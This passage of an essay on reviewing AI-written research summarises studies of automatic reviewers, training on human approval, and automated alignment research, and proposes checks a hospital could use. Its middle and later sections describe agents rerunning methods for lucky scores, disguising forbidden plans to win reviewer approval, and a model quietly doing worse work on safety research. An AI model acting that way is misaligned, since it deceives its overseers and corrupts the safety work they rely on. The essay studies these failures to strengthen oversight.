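An AI critic is useful only if its review changes when the argument gets worse. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, TACL, 2026) tested this by using a model to damage the reasoning in 133 papers from leading AI conferences. In one paper, the model changed a claim to have beaten certain earlier methods into a claim to have beaten all of them. In another, it lowered a score in the results from 0.907 to 0.807 and left the conclusion alone. People who examined a sample of the edits thought about 90 percent of them made the paper less sound.

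Trivial edits can also change a model's review, so Dycke and Gurevych made other versions of the papers with only cosmetic changes, such as British spelling or moved captions. They had twelve automatic reviewers assess every version, then compared the number of comments about the soundness of the research, how positive the comments were and the paper's score. Damaged reasoning had no significantly greater effect than cosmetic changes on any of the three measures.

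To check that their method could detect an effect, they created a mock reviewer that was given each error in advance and mentioned it. Its reviews of damaged papers differed from its reviews of cosmetically edited ones by an average of 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the best real reviewer.

Dycke and Gurevych measured average effects, so some individual reviews may have mentioned an error. The reviews also varied so much after cosmetic changes that a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The reviewers ran on older models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Current models may do better, since the AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study, described earlier, raised many of the same objections as the human experts.

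Still, a hospital shouldn't rely on an AI reviewer's approval of the reasoning in its drug memo until it has tested the reviewer. The hospital could change "lowers" to "raises" in a few old memos, alter a number in a few others, and only correct the spelling in the rest. If the reviewer rates them all equally well, its approval isn't evidence that the argument is sound. The test doesn't depend on what the reviewer understands about anyone's aims.

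### Mistakes a reviewer wouldn't expect

Some errors may be especially hard for people to catch. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine a popular plan in which AI agents do more and more of AI safety research, including assessing whether the next model is safe to use. They argue that the plan could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

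Much of this research consists of fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, such as deciding what an honesty test on one model implies about a more capable one. Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because training on human approval then teaches a model to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

Suppose a model's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training on the reviewers' feedback removes 76 of those 80 but none of the other 20, because the feedback doesn't penalize them. Of the 24 errors that remain, reviewers catch four and miss 20, so they see 95 percent fewer errors than before.

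Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test of whether a model is secretly scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model tell that it is being tested. A reviewer who has correctly worked out that the agent wanted a fair test might never look at the file name, because a person with that aim would be unlikely to choose such a revealing name. Reviewers find human errors partly by imagining how someone with a given aim could go wrong, and that works less well if the writer goes wrong in unfamiliar ways.

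Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being mistaken. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on one assumption with a 10 percent chance of being false, that chance is at least 10 percent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that the shared assumption might be the persona selection model, the theory described earlier that chatbot users mostly deal with one trained character. They think current forms of debate don't solve this problem, because debate treats an argument as a chain of deductions rather than as overlapping evidence.

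The argument about training on approval is convincing, but Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how large the effect is. They do report high rates of cheating and false claims of success when models face impossible coding tasks. Those rates include only the cases someone caught, so they don't measure how many errors go unnoticed. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, and whole fields have held false beliefs for decades. Other scientists usually corrected those beliefs eventually, but there may be no chance to correct a wrong assessment of a very powerful AI.

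### Judging the work and judging how it came about

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone could evaluate a string theory textbook by reading it and trying to follow the physics, or evaluate the process behind it by looking into who wrote it and whether other physicists had reviewed it.

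People usually mix the two. Carlsmith imagines a detective who hears a detailed and consistent alibi from a suspect, Bob. The detective believes it partly because of the detail, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent so much without contradicting himself. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's checks may catch an employee's honest programming mistakes but miss a bug the employee has deliberately hidden. The checks are good enough only if the manager also has reason to think the employee isn't hiding anything.

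The writer's aim matters here even to a reviewer who would prefer to judge only the text. Reviewers of human research can usually assume that a colleague was trying to get the right answer, and their methods may depend on that assumption more than they realise. Carlsmith points out that evidence of that aim may be harder to get for an AI, so a reviewer might need to examine its output more strictly than a colleague's.

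One response is to choose tasks where the output can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults of AI models to reduce, such as deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and received scores from public benchmarks. For every fault, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one, though the humans had no chance to revise theirs.

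Chen and colleagues could score an agent's method without guessing what the agent meant, but the process still mattered. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. A lucky score looks the same as a deserved one, so the researchers had to look at the agents' working, where one agent had written that it was playing "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of the 26 attempts reached the top three for its fault, though none of the cheating attempts became a reported method.

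Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to work that no benchmark can measure. Recommending a drug is partly work of that kind. Researchers can count deaths, but no benchmark can determine how many extra deaths from bleeding are acceptable for each heart attack prevented.

### An aim that the text doesn't disclose

In eight of the cheating attempts, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. Each agent had an aim in writing its proposal, but a different one from the aim it presented. In November 2026, OpenAI reported a less obvious case, in which one of its models had done worse work on some safety research than on comparable tasks and had not said so.

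A reviewer of such work could correctly see what it was supposed to achieve and still blame its weaknesses on the difficulty of the task. Charity makes this worse, because a reviewer who assumes the writer was doing its best and repairs each weak step may end up with sound work but will never learn that the writer was holding back. An open refusal would have been much less harmful, because the person who set the task would have known to give it to someone else.

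Reviewers can rarely detect an undisclosed aim from one piece of work, since honest writers also produce weak work. They can compare a model's work on many tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, and see whether the quality drops when the model might object to the purpose. They can also examine the model's activations or written reasoning, as Carlsmith suggests, although the written reasoning often omits things that influenced the model.

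Debate might help, because an opponent trained to win is rewarded for exposing poor work. But the two debaters are often copies of the same model. If that model tends to withhold effort on a certain kind of research, the opponent may also do a poor job of criticising that research. A critic from a different company would be less likely to have the same tendency, but it would also need to be good enough to find the faults.

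### What a reviewer can ask for instead

Suppose a model gives a hospital a 200-page report that recommends withdrawing a drug. The hospital can't safely assume that the whole report was written with a single honest aim. But it can still ask for several things that are useful whether or not the model meant anything it wrote.

The hospital should first ask for the main claim and its premises in plain sentences, including how the premises combine. "The drug is unsafe" is too vague to check. A reviewer can check "Among patients over 65 who started the drug, at least two of these three trials found more deaths than among patients who didn't" because it specifies which patients count and how many trials could be wrong before the claim fails. Alice has to state her argument this way in a debate, and doing so would stop anyone from later switching between patients who started the drug and patients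 who finished it. The hospital needs only the premises that would change its decision.

The report should also mark the claims its recommendation depends on, so that reviewers can focus on them. If the recommendation depends on twelve independent claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all twelve are true is about 54 percent. With three such claims, it is about 86 percent. A reviewer who sees twelve marked claims can ask for an argument that depends on fewer, or for more evidence for each.

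A model could mark the wrong claims, by mistake or to draw attention away from a weak one, so the reviewer should also check some unmarked claims. If three of 60 unmarked claims are both essential and false, checking ten at random has about a 43 percent chance of finding at least one. The reviewer can also ask another model to reverse an unmarked claim and see whether the recommendation still follows.

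Commitments are more useful if someone records them before the results are in. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method in a short paper before training began, then froze the paper so that the agent couldn't invent a different rationale afterwards. A second model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way, or if the paper left out a detail that a reader would need to repeat the work. Before the model sees the records, the hospital could likewise have it write down which death rates would change its recommendation. The hospital should also keep the conversation that produced the report, so that reviewers can cross-examine the model in a copy of it and add the answers to the record.

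Finally, a person should answer for the report. Like authors who submit videos to STOC, that person should be able to explain the argument, whether or not they thought of it. They could miss the same unfamiliar mistakes as any other reader, so their signature doesn't replace the other checks. But they can find out what the model was told to do, remember what they conceded last month, and withdraw the report if an essential claim turns out to be false. If the report gives two deadlines for stopping the drug, they can also decide which one the hospital will follow.
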